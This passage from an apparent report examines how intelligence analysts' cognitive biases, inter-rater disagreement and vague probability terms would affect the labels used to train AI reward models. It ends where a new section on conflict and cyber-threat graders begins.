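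Thinking in gist can also be a strength. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. A novice could have checked the tubes against an export rule, found that they were made of a controlled alloy and more than 75 mm wide, and concluded that they had a nuclear use. In tests the tubes failed at 96,000 to 100,100 revolutions per minute (rpm), just above the 90,000 expected in a working centrifuge, so they technically met the requirement. Nuclear engineers at the US Department of Energy thought this margin too thin for continuous use. They compared the tubes to a car that can briefly reach 6,500 rpm but can't cross the country at that speed.

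The tubes turned out to be for rockets, but a CIA centrifuge analyst, also an expert, had concluded that they had little use except in enriching uranium. Broniatowski attributes the disagreement partly to what each expert knew, since a centrifuge specialist may know little about rockets. Expert intuition helps most on questions within the expert's field, so an agency that sends every question to every labeller loses much of the benefit of their expertise.

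### A tendency to believe the statement

The survey of national security officials described earlier, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, included an experiment that is closer to grading. On one question, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, their sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% on 244.

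The officials tended to believe whichever statement they received. This may be because it is easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or because people like to agree. Either way, graders would probably approve too many of a model's answers, since each answer is also a statement they are given to judge.

The same survey gives little reason to think officials are better calibrated than the crowdworkers who usually label commercial data. The 775 online respondents who took one version of it were about as overconfident as the officials. Officials may still know more about their subjects, and the survey asked for quick judgements, but their jobs had not taught them how far to trust those judgements.

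A developer can reduce this bias fairly easily by asking the question both ways. Suppose one group of labellers puts the chance that a claim is true at 65%, and a similar group puts the chance that it is false at 45%. The second answer implies a 55% chance that the claim is true. Averaging 65% and 55% gives 60%, and the tendency to agree largely cancels out. Averaging more answers to the original question would only make the 65% estimate more precise.

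### Competing hypotheses

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It is a popular explanation for the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. American and British agencies teach a remedy called the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. The analyst:

1. lists every hypothesis that could explain the situation;
2. draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence;
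3. marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis;
4. removes items that fit all the hypotheses equally well, since they can't help anyone choose;
5. rejects the hypotheses with the most evidence against them and treats the one with the least as the most likely;
6. checks how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions, and names future events that would support or undermine it.

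The method ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start. In an invented example, warships gather near a disputed island. In the past, 95% of such gatherings were exercises and 5% were preparations for an attack. Analysts learn that the ships are carrying live ammunition, which happens in 90% of attacks and 30% of exercises. They also learn that the navy has cancelled leave, which happens in 80% of attacks and 40% of exercises. Both items count against an exercise and neither counts against an attack, so the table favours an attack. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a different answer. If the two items are otherwise unrelated, the odds of an attack are:

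5/95 × 90/30 × 80/40 = 30/95

That is a probability of 24%, so an exercise is still about three times as likely.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A random half took a half-day course in the technique and then used it. The other half took the course only after the experiment.

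Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also received 12 facts about the man, such as his language, and learned how common each was in every tribe. By Bayes' theorem, he most likely belonged to the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%.

| What the analyst did | Used the technique | Did not |
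|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only the supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Scored all the evidence by the same rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The totals vary because some analysts in the comparison group didn't leave enough working to judge.)

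The technique made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the analysts who used it, 36% were right, compared with 33% of the others and 25% expected from guessing. The effect size, phi, was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The technique made analysts pay more attention to which facts were informative (phi = 0.48) but less likely to use the tribes' sizes (phi = −0.43). Few analysts in either group relied on supporting evidence alone, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Only five of the 25 analysts with the training followed the technique's central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis.

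The inconsistency is worrying for anyone collecting labels, because a method that makes people less consistent adds noise to labels even if it removes a bias. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who were consistent in scoring the evidence chose the right tribe, compared with only nine of the 29 who were inconsistent, though these numbers are tiny.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the technique than it may seem. With about 25 people in each group, it couldn't rule out an improvement of 20 percentage points. It also gave the analysts all four hypotheses, and everyone in the comparison group listed them without help. In real work the technique may help most by prompting analysts to think of explanations they would have missed, which this task couldn't measure. Dhami and colleagues argue that real problems are messier, so a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to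 do better on real ones. Their argument is plausible for weighing evidence, but less so for thinking of hypotheses.

A British experiment on the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches also found no significant reduction in confirmation bias. An earlier study of 24 people, reviewed by Dhami and colleagues, found a reduction only among participants without experience in analysis, partly because the experienced ones had shown less bias to begin with. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also compared the technique with statistical pooling, a method for combining judgements.

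### Training in how confident to be

Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course consists of three to four hours of videos and quizzes with feedback.

One exercise in the course uses an imaginary bet. An analyst who claims to be 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Someone who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number until the two bets seem equally good. In another exercise, analysts assume that their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

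Before and after the course, the analysts answered two sets of 20 questions about the populations of large cities. In one set they judged whether statements were true and gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%. In the other they gave a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

The analysts were badly overconfident when giving ranges. Averaged over both tests, their 90% ranges contained the right figure only about 56% of the time. The course substantially reduced this overconfidence (d = 1.17, where 0.8 usually counts as a large effect). The analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). An analyst who improved on one task was no more likely to improve on the other.

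Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general without making them better at telling when they were right. This may be because the course material contained repeated warnings about overconfidence and much less about underconfidence. Average bias across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but only because overconfidence on one task cancelled out underconfidence on the other. An evaluator who looked only at that average could have concluded that the analysts were almost perfectly calibrated.

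A shorter intervention had a similar effect on the officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The group would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

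Neither study shows that the gains last. Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test about two days after the course on average, and there was no untrained comparison group. The officials answered only one survey. Elsewhere, an hour of online training durably improved the forecasts of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, and Dhami and colleagues cite a video game that reduced several biases for at least two months. But nobody appears to have shown a lasting improvement in working analysts, or one that carried over from quizzes to their own reports.

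A course that lowers confidence would help a group like the officials but harm one like the Canadian forecasters, so a developer needs to know whether the labellers are overconfident or underconfident before choosing any training.

### Grading AI after thinking with it

If the CIA puts AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software as planned, many of the people who grade models will also use them to draft reports. The CIA journal article mentioned earlier warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight, but it gives no experimental data to support this. It also argues that a model can influence analysts before there is any draft to judge, by affecting how they frame a problem and which options they consider. An analyst may then approve a model's answer because a similar model led them to see the question that way.

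No published experiment appears to have given working analysts AI advice and then had them grade AI answers. The nearest evidence is the general finding that people's later judgements are biased towards their first impressions. If an analyst's first impression comes from the model, their grade is not independent of the model's answer.

As a precaution, analysts can write down their own answers before they see the model's. This takes time, and analysts who have committed to an answer may then favour whichever draft agrees with it. It is probably still worthwhile, because analysts who all start from the model's answer will share its errors. If they start from their own answers, those answers will often differ, so averaging the labels will cancel out some of the errors.

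An agency could test the precaution fairly easily by randomly assigning analysts to work on a problem with or without a model. All of them would then grade the same answers, some of which would contain known mistakes. If the analysts who had used the model caught fewer of these mistakes, the difference would give the agency a rough measure of how much independence it was losing.

### Why real forecasts look better

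These experiments seem hard to reconcile with the Canadian forecasts, which separated events from non-events very well and erred on the side of caution. This is partly because the studies measured different things. A framing experiment tests whether people give the same answer to two versions of a question. An analyst who forecasts an event in only one wording may be inconsistent in the same way, but the forecasts wouldn't show it.

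The artificial tasks may also exaggerate bias, because analysts can't use their extensive knowledge of real countries on a problem about a fictional tribe. However, the accountants' framing effects were no smaller on business problems, and Reyna said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* that framing effects have predicted behaviour outside the laboratory.

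Review by managers is another possible explanation, which Mandel and Barnes used to account for the Canadians' caution. But in the calibration study, Kelly and Mandel found underconfidence on the true-or-false statements, though they had expected overconfidence because nobody would hold the analysts accountable for their quiz answers. So analysts can be too cautious even when no manager reviews their answers. Review also doesn't always improve judgement, since discussion among people with similar views can make a group more extreme.

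The choice of questions probably explains more of the analysts' caution than accountability does. People are usually underconfident on easy questions, and the analysts in the calibration study got 80% of the true-or-false statements right before training. Easy questions could therefore explain their caution and some of the Canadians'. But the Canadians were more cautious on harder questions, which accountability explains better, so both explanations are probably partly right.

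Labels are also likely to be worse than the Canadian forecasts because the questions will probably be harder. Developers have the most reason to pay for labels on hard questions, because a model that already answers easy questions well has less to learn from them.

### What would reach the labels

Overconfidence can affect preferences even though a preference contains no probability. Suppose an analyst feels 90% sure of a claim, but claims held with that confidence are true only 57% of the time, as in the officials' survey. One draft calls the claim "likely", which is correct under the American standards, and another calls it "very likely". The analyst will probably see the first draft as timid and choose the second. If enough labellers do this, the reward model will learn to penalise well-calibrated drafts. Telling labellers whether their group tends to be overconfident or underconfident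 might help, as the two-minute briefing did, but someone would have to measure that first.

The tendency to believe a statement should distort single grades more than comparisons. A labeller who accepts claims too readily will give both drafts in a comparison some undeserved credit, but much of it cancels out when the labeller chooses between them. To offset the bias in single grades, the interface can have the labeller judge both whether a claim is true and whether it is false.

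Framing would matter when two drafts describe the same facts differently. One might say that a strike would destroy 200 of 600 missile launchers, and another that it would leave 400 intact. An interface could show both numbers next to each draft. Telling labellers to read the figures carefully looks less promising, because the accountants showed the effect after being told that the numbers were exact. Developers can also include pairs of drafts that differ only in framing. If labellers consistently prefer one wording, that preference is a bias, and developers can leave those comparisons out of the training data.

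Confirmation bias is the hardest of these to remove, particularly when a whole office holds the same view and its analysts all prefer the draft that agrees with them. The analysis of competing hypotheses has not been shown to help, and it takes too long to use on every comparison. A quicker method is to ask graders how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Dhami and colleagues cite experiments in which this made people less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence, though Kelly and Mandel note that similar prompts to consider alternatives have had little support. An interface could also hide a draft's conclusion while the analyst grades how well the draft describes its sources. Nobody seems to have tested this on analysts, but it would prevent agreement with the conclusion from affecting that part of the grade.

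## How far do raters agree about the same analysis?

Comparing two people's grades for the same report can show where they disagree, but not where they make the same mistake. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) describes how ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each tradecraft standard and publishes the best examples every year. An archive of these grades would be an obvious source of training data, but ODNI doesn't appear to have published anything on how well its graders agree.

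### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

The best public evidence comes from an experiment that IARPA funded at the University of Melbourne. Fifteen people graded 64 reports with ODNI's rating scale, which the researchers had reworded slightly for readers who didn't know the jargon. The raters had finished or were working towards research degrees in the humanities and had experience of marking essays, but they were not analysts.

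The reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The writers were members of the research team, junior analysts from an intelligence organisation, and people who had answered Facebook advertisements. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgements, because the invented problems had none. A report could earn from 0 points (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of seven of the remaining eight standards, and the researchers added up the points.

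The raters first trained together for two hours. In groups of three, they graded a sample report individually and then argued until they agreed. The groups then compared their grades and settled their differences over what each standard meant. They did the same with two more reports, and then everyone graded a final one alone as a check. Over the next four working days, they graded all 64 reports under supervision, without discussing them.

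The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports themselves:

ICC = variation between reports / (variation between reports + variation between raters of the same report)

The ICC would be 1 if all raters gave the same report the same score, and about 0 if scores depended only on the rater. By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

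| Number of raters averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

Even after two hours of joint training, only about 37% of the variation in individual raters' scores reflected differences between the reports. The rest came from differences between raters and from inconsistent scoring.

Raters agreed least on the standard for visual material, and even the average of all 15 raters wasn't very reliable on it. Leaving it out raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters to six (0.768). A developer whose model writes only text could drop this standard without losing relevant feedback.

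### What the raters disagreed about

The raters discussed the scale afterwards in a three-hour focus group. One often had trouble choosing between "fair" and "good" when a report gave a subject more than a sentence but didn't treat it at length. Another thought the scale gave too much credit for headings and neatly separated sections, even when the work under them was weak. A report could also score very highly without addressing the question. An author who stated a probability without explaining it got a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. Because nobody had told the raters how much each standard should count, some used their own weights.

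Two careful people could disagree on any of these points without either misreading the report. Some of the complaints would worry a developer even if all the raters had agreed, because a reward model trained on these grades could learn to reward headings and penalise explanations of probabilities.

The grade for accurate judgements doesn't measure accuracy, because raters marking a new report can't know whether its forecasts will come true. Raters instead decide whether the report's judgements are unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, which the researchers scored as 0, 1 and 2 points. A report that states its conclusion flatly therefore scores higher than one that says what the conclusion depends on, whichever turns out to be right. Scores on this standard had little correlation with scores on the others.

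### How many graders does a reliable grade need?

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists first used to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer, gives the reliability of an average of K raters:

reliability = K × icc / (1 + (K − 1) × icc)

Here icc is the figure for one rater. With three raters, the formula gives (3 × 0.366) / (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 1.098 / 1.732, or 0.63, slightly above the 0.608 in the experiment. With seven:

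(7 × 0.366) / (1 + 6 × 0.366) = 2.562 / 3.196 = 0.80

An agency that wanted a reliability of 0.8 would therefore need about seven people to grade each answer, or 7,000 grades for 1,000 answers. A reliability of 0.9 would take 16 people. These numbers are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the single-rater ICC runs from 0.268 to 0.495. Anywhere from about four to eleven raters might be enough for 0.8. If the standard on visual material were left out, about four would probably be enough.

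The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it counts an error they all share as agreement. In Melbourne the raters worked in silence, but they had just spent two hours agreeing on one interpretation of the scale. If part of that interpretation was wrong, all 15 would have applied it, which would have raised the ICC.

### Would analysts agree more?

Using humanities graduates as raters could have biased the result in either direction. Analysts know the standards from their training, and ODNI's evaluators have years of practice, which should make them more consistent. But the graduates had marked plenty of essays, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why newly recruited professional raters would do much better. They left the question open for senior evaluators.

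Other factors could make raters agree less about real intelligence reports. Real problems are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles, and graders may not all have access to the same compartments. The Melbourne reports also varied a lot in quality. Other users of the writing platform rated 40 of them, and those ratings ran from 10 to 85 out of 100. Real reports presumably differ less because they have already been through editors and managers.

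That alone can lower the ICC a good deal. If the raters disagree exactly as much as before but the variation between reports halves, the ICC falls from 0.366 to about 0.22, and a reliability of 0.8 takes 14 raters instead of seven. Labellers for a language model may well face this situation, because they often compare several answers from the same model to the same question. On balance, the reliability of a single analyst's grades in a labelling project seems more likely to be below the Melbourne figure than above it.

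At ODNI, two evaluators grade each report independently and then discuss their grades, and a third checks the result. Nobody outside ODNI knows how reliable this procedure is, but it uses three people per report, whereas people running a labelling project may be tempted to use only one.

### What training adds

Members of the same research group had earlier tested how much training matters. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) had 41 postgraduate students in London grade 27 reports, with three students grading each report. The students' only preparation was half an hour to read the scale. Another 36 students then spent 45 minutes in small groups, grading a practice report and agreeing on the result. Each of them then graded one of 13 reports alone.

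| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, average of three raters | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.293 | 0.614 |

The figure for the trained students is almost the same as the 0.608 for three raters in Melbourne. The samples were so small that both confidence intervals for the ICC include zero, even though the improvement looks large. Marcoci and colleagues also chose the 13 reports because the untrained students had disagreed about them most. Agreement on such reports would probably have risen at a second attempt even without training, since part of the original disagreement was due to chance. The students who graded the same report had also trained together, so each group could have settled on an interpretation that other groups didn't share.

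The rise in the correlation with expert ratings is some evidence against that last possibility. The "experts", though, were members of the research team who had also written reports for the trial and discussed the problems at length, so they were rating work from their own circle. Three of them, giving each report a single mark out of 100, reached an ICC of 0.794, well above the trained students' ICC with a detailed scale. Knowing the problem well may help a grader more than a rubric does, or these raters may have agreed only because they had talked so much with each other.

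Training made the students agree more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material, but not about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements or the logic of the argument. Source description is also one of the areas where Gemini and Copilot did worst in Borek and Marcotte's evaluation, so analysts' feedback may be least consistent where it would be most useful for training a model. Marcoci and colleagues call the effect of training negligible for a single rater, and they advise against letting any analyst produce an assessment alone.

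Agreement also depended on how the grades were combined. Under a second scoring rule, which required a report to reach a minimum level on every standard to earn a given overall grade, the ICC was about zero without training and 0.491 with it. A strict rule makes sense because good charts shouldn't make up for bad logic, but it also means that one disputed grade can determine the overall grade.

### One word, several probabilities

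Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that the general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

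A scale that NATO members use for incoming information shows how common such misunderstandings can be. It gives each item a letter for its source and a number for the information itself:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtfully true |
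| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | reliability unknown | 6 | truth unknown |

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) asked 37 US Army captains to estimate the probability that an item with each rating was true. The captains were about to finish a course for intelligence officers and could consult the Army manual that defines the ratings. Their answers still ranged from 40% to 80% for "possibly true" and from a little over 50% to 90% for "probably true". Samet had excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the full group probably disagreed more.

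On average, the captains read "probably true" as 79% and "improbable" as 21%. ODNI's current standards define "probable" as 55–80% and "improbable" as 20–45%, so each average falls near the end of the official range farthest from 50%. If an analyst follows the standards and writes "probable" for a 60% chance, a reader could easily take it to mean something nearer 80%. Readers in Stastny and Lehner's study had the same difficulty with whole passages.

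### Rating the same source

Officers also disagree when they assign the ratings. Samet cites an exercise in which officers on an intelligence course rated items that had an official answer. The number they gave the information differed from the official one 49% of the time. A step-by-step flow chart for making the decision made no difference.

The manual says that the letter and the number should be independent, because a poor source can report something true. Only 10 of the 37 captains treated them as independent. The other 27 expected a B source to come with a 2, a C source with a 3, and so on. In a field exercise that Samet also describes, such matching pairs made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone 74%.

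Raters who nearly always write B2 will often agree, whatever they are rating. If two officers each gave B2 to a random 74% of items, both would give it to about 55% of all items (0.74 × 0.74). A developer who saw 55% agreement might think the officers had noticed something about the sources. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as the ICC, which would be about zero for these two officers.

Individuals don't always agree with themselves either. In Samet's study, the captains also chose which of two reports with different ratings was more likely to be true. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) note that in about a third of cases, a captain's choice didn't clearly match the probabilities they had given. In their own experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged combinations of letters and numbers, and answered many of the questions twice. Analysts who changed their answers a lot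 on one kind of combination tended to do so on others, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51. An agency could therefore repeat some questions to look for steadier labellers. It couldn't assume that analysts would be steadier than other people, since 175 members of the public responded in much the same way.

### What is lost when numbers become words

Asking for a number prevents many of these misunderstandings, but officials often object that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. They grouped the forecasts into broader categories, replaced each forecast with its category's midpoint, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

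| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven terms | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Three levels, as in low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two levels, as when a report says "we assess" or doesn't | 31.4% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were very good to begin with. A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores 0.01. As "very likely", it becomes 87.5%, the middle of ODNI's range, and scores 0.016. With only two levels, it becomes 75% and scores 0.0625, more than six times as bad as the original.

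For most forecasters, then, ODNI's seven terms lose very little. But the 0.7% figure includes only the loss from rounding. It assumes that every reader takes "very likely" to mean exactly 87.5%, and Samet's captains show that readers don't. The strongest reason to collect numbers is that 70% means the same thing to everyone who reads it, including the people who prepare the training data. The extra precision is a smaller benefit, except with the best forecasters.

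These were volunteers, not analysts, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not hold for longer-range judgements. People who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use finer distinctions than others. Friedman and colleagues detected no effect of education or skill with numbers after allowing for each person's overall accuracy. Analysts recruited as labellers can therefore probably learn to give useful numerical judgements even if they dislike numbers.

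### Which labels are most repeatable?

Nobody has asked the same analysts for all four kinds of label and compared how well they agree, so any ranking of the four by agreement is partly guesswork. People seem to agree more about how to rank items than about what value to give each one. Samet's captains gave very different probabilities to the 25 combinations of letters A to E and numbers 1 to 5, but they ranked them in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains. This favours asking which of two drafts is better rather than asking for a grade.

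That test is easy, though, because A1 obviously outranks C3. Two drafts may each be better on different standards, and the choice would then depend on how much weight each grader privately gives to each standard. Studies of experts who grade AI output test this more directly.

Numerical probabilities are probably the next most repeatable. Analysts can still disagree about how likely an event is, but they aren't disagreeing about what a word like "likely" means. One person's overall grade for a report is unreliable, and such grades are usable only when averaged over several people. Source ratings look no more reliable, given how often officers missed the official answer.

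Raters might agree more often on narrower questions. Bishop describes how editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, tagged each of their corrections with the tradecraft standard it served. Two editors should agree more easily on whether a sentence fails to describe its source than on whether a report is "good" or "excellent", though Bishop gives no figures on this. A model could also learn from such tags what each correction was for.

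Even if raters agreed closely, their labels could be wrong. Raters agree most easily about features they can see at a glance, such as a heading or an approved estimative term, and an agency that rewarded its labellers for agreeing would push them towards grading on those features. The invented problems in the London and Melbourne experiments had known solutions, so the researchers could have checked whether the reports with higher grades reached the right answer more often. They left that for later work, and the reports that all 15 raters rated highly may have been no more correct than the ones they rated poorly.

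## What does a model learn when its expert graders disagree?

A reward model gives each draft a single score, even when the analysts who labelled it disagreed. What the model learns depends on why they disagreed. Careless mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but tastes the analysts share or conflicts between their standards can change what the model learns to prefer.

### Random errors and consistent ones

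Suppose that 90% of analysts would prefer draft A to draft B if they read both carefully. But the labellers are rushed, and one time in five they pick the draft they like less. The share of labels that favour A is then:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward model fits the gap between the two scores to this share. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

- without errors: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20
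- with errors: ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05

Draft A still scores higher, but its lead is less than half what it was. If labellers slip equally often on every pair, and less than half the time, the ranking stays the same and an agency needs only more labels to find it. The slips would lower the chance that a majority of three labellers picks A from 97% to 83%.

The smaller gap still affects training, because reinforcement learning balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the model changes less than the analysts would want.

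Random errors also make the worst drafts look less bad than they are. If one label in five is a slip, no draft can win more than 80% of the labels, and no learned gap can exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Suppose 99% of careful analysts would reject a draft that invents a source. The true gap is 4.60, but the reward model learns 1.35, not much more than the 1.05 it learns for an ordinary flaw.

This arithmetic assumes plenty of labels, but analysts with security clearances will supply few. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which even low levels of random error badly damaged reward models.

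A consistent bias is worse, because it can reverse the ranking of two drafts. In the naval base example, suppose the well-sourced draft A deserves its lead of 0.8 over the flat assertion in draft B. If the analysts also prefer confident prose, and this adds 1.0 to draft B's score, the gap becomes −0.2 and the share who pick A falls from 69% to 45%. Collecting more labels would only confirm the reversed ranking. If the preference added 3.0 instead, 90% would pick B, and the agency would see strong agreement on the worse draft.

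Labellers can also split into camps. Suppose half of them want the warning at the top and choose draft A 90% of the time, while the other half want the caveats first and choose draft B 90% of the time. Each draft gets half the labels, so the reward model learns that the two are equally good, though hardly any of the labellers think so. If the first camp makes up 60% of the panel, A gets 58% of the labels and the model scores it 0.32 higher than B. Whoever picks the panel therefore decides which draft scores higher, probably without knowing it.

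### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

Jafari and colleagues found such camps among psychiatrists. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 responses.

Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then rated all 360 responses alone on eight factors, using five-point scales, without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

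| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every figure for a single rater is in the range that researchers usually call poor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 with all the factors taken together. The humanities graduates who graded intelligence reports in Melbourne reached 0.366, so professional expertise does not guarantee agreement.

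The psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points. The paper presents suicide and self-harm as the areas of widest disagreement, although its table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations.

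Much of the disagreement was in the same direction. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on "boundaries", which covers whether a response makes clear what an AI can't do and refers the user to a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

Interviews with the raters showed that they disagreed because they applied different standards. Rater C gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, reasoning that nobody can know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

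The three raters also had different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and passed most of those that couldn't. Rater B cared whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail by making the person close the chat. Rater C looked for awareness of the user's culture and was the strictest overall.

The psychiatrists also didn't always judge the eight scales separately. Their ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so they were mostly recording one impression of danger twice. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries were also closely correlated (0.901), but Rater C's were almost unrelated (0.051). An agency that asks analysts to grade work on each of the nine tradecraft standards could similarly get one overall impression repeated nine times from some analysts but not from others.

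Agreement also varied with the model. The raters disagreed most about boundaries when grading GPT-5's responses, and most about empathy when grading Grok-4's. An agency that changes models would therefore have to measure its graders' agreement again.

### The case against averaging

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no expert holds. On their scale for boundaries, for example, a 4 means that the response states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. A 2 means that it gives no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. If Rater A gives a 4 and Rater C a 2, the average is 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still a little too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged it that way.

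The researchers also doubt that more discussion would help. Long training sessions could make experts conform to one another without changing their minds. Settling a dispute would require one expert to give up a defensible view, and it assumes that there is a right answer. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers would rather have experts declare their outlook before they start, and would have a person review cases where experts disagree widely. Later sections cover methods that keep individual raters' views separate.

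The argument is strongest on boundaries, but even there a better form might have reduced the conflict. If it had asked whether the response says it is an AI and whether it recommends professional help, Rater A and Rater C would probably have given the same yes-or-no answers. They would still have disagreed about how much each point matters, but the developer would know what the dispute was about and could decide it openly.

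The low ICCs also overstate the problem for preference labels. The study's version of the ICC counts a difference in strictness between raters as disagreement, but strictness cancels out in a comparison because a strict rater marks down both drafts. Comparisons wouldn't fix the ratings on boundaries, where Rater C gave nearly everything the same mark, but they might help with the other factors.

The scores also don't always fit the interviews. Rater C gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, 4.73 and 4.78, and the researchers take this to mean that C saw the most danger. But on the scales printed in the paper, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the raters used those scales, C judged the responses to be safer than any other rater did, which doesn't fit the account of a single consistent outlook.

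Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't separate differences between raters from a rater's own inconsistency. It had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues describe the study as proof that such disagreement can happen and call for other panels to repeat it.

Its relevance to intelligence depends on whether the label records a judgement of value or of fact. Whether an AI must always announce itself is a question of values, while whether a naval base will reopen by June is a question of fact. If two analysts give different probabilities for the reopening, one is further from the truth, and averaging the two is sensible. Preferences between drafts are more like the psychiatrists' ratings. An analyst who fears missing an attack and one who fears raising a false alarm can agree on every fact and still want different reports. Rater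 B also said that each rater has to imagine the person receiving the response and may imagine someone different. Analysts have the same difficulty when they grade a draft without knowing which official will read it.

### Experts who grade reports on conflict and cyber threats

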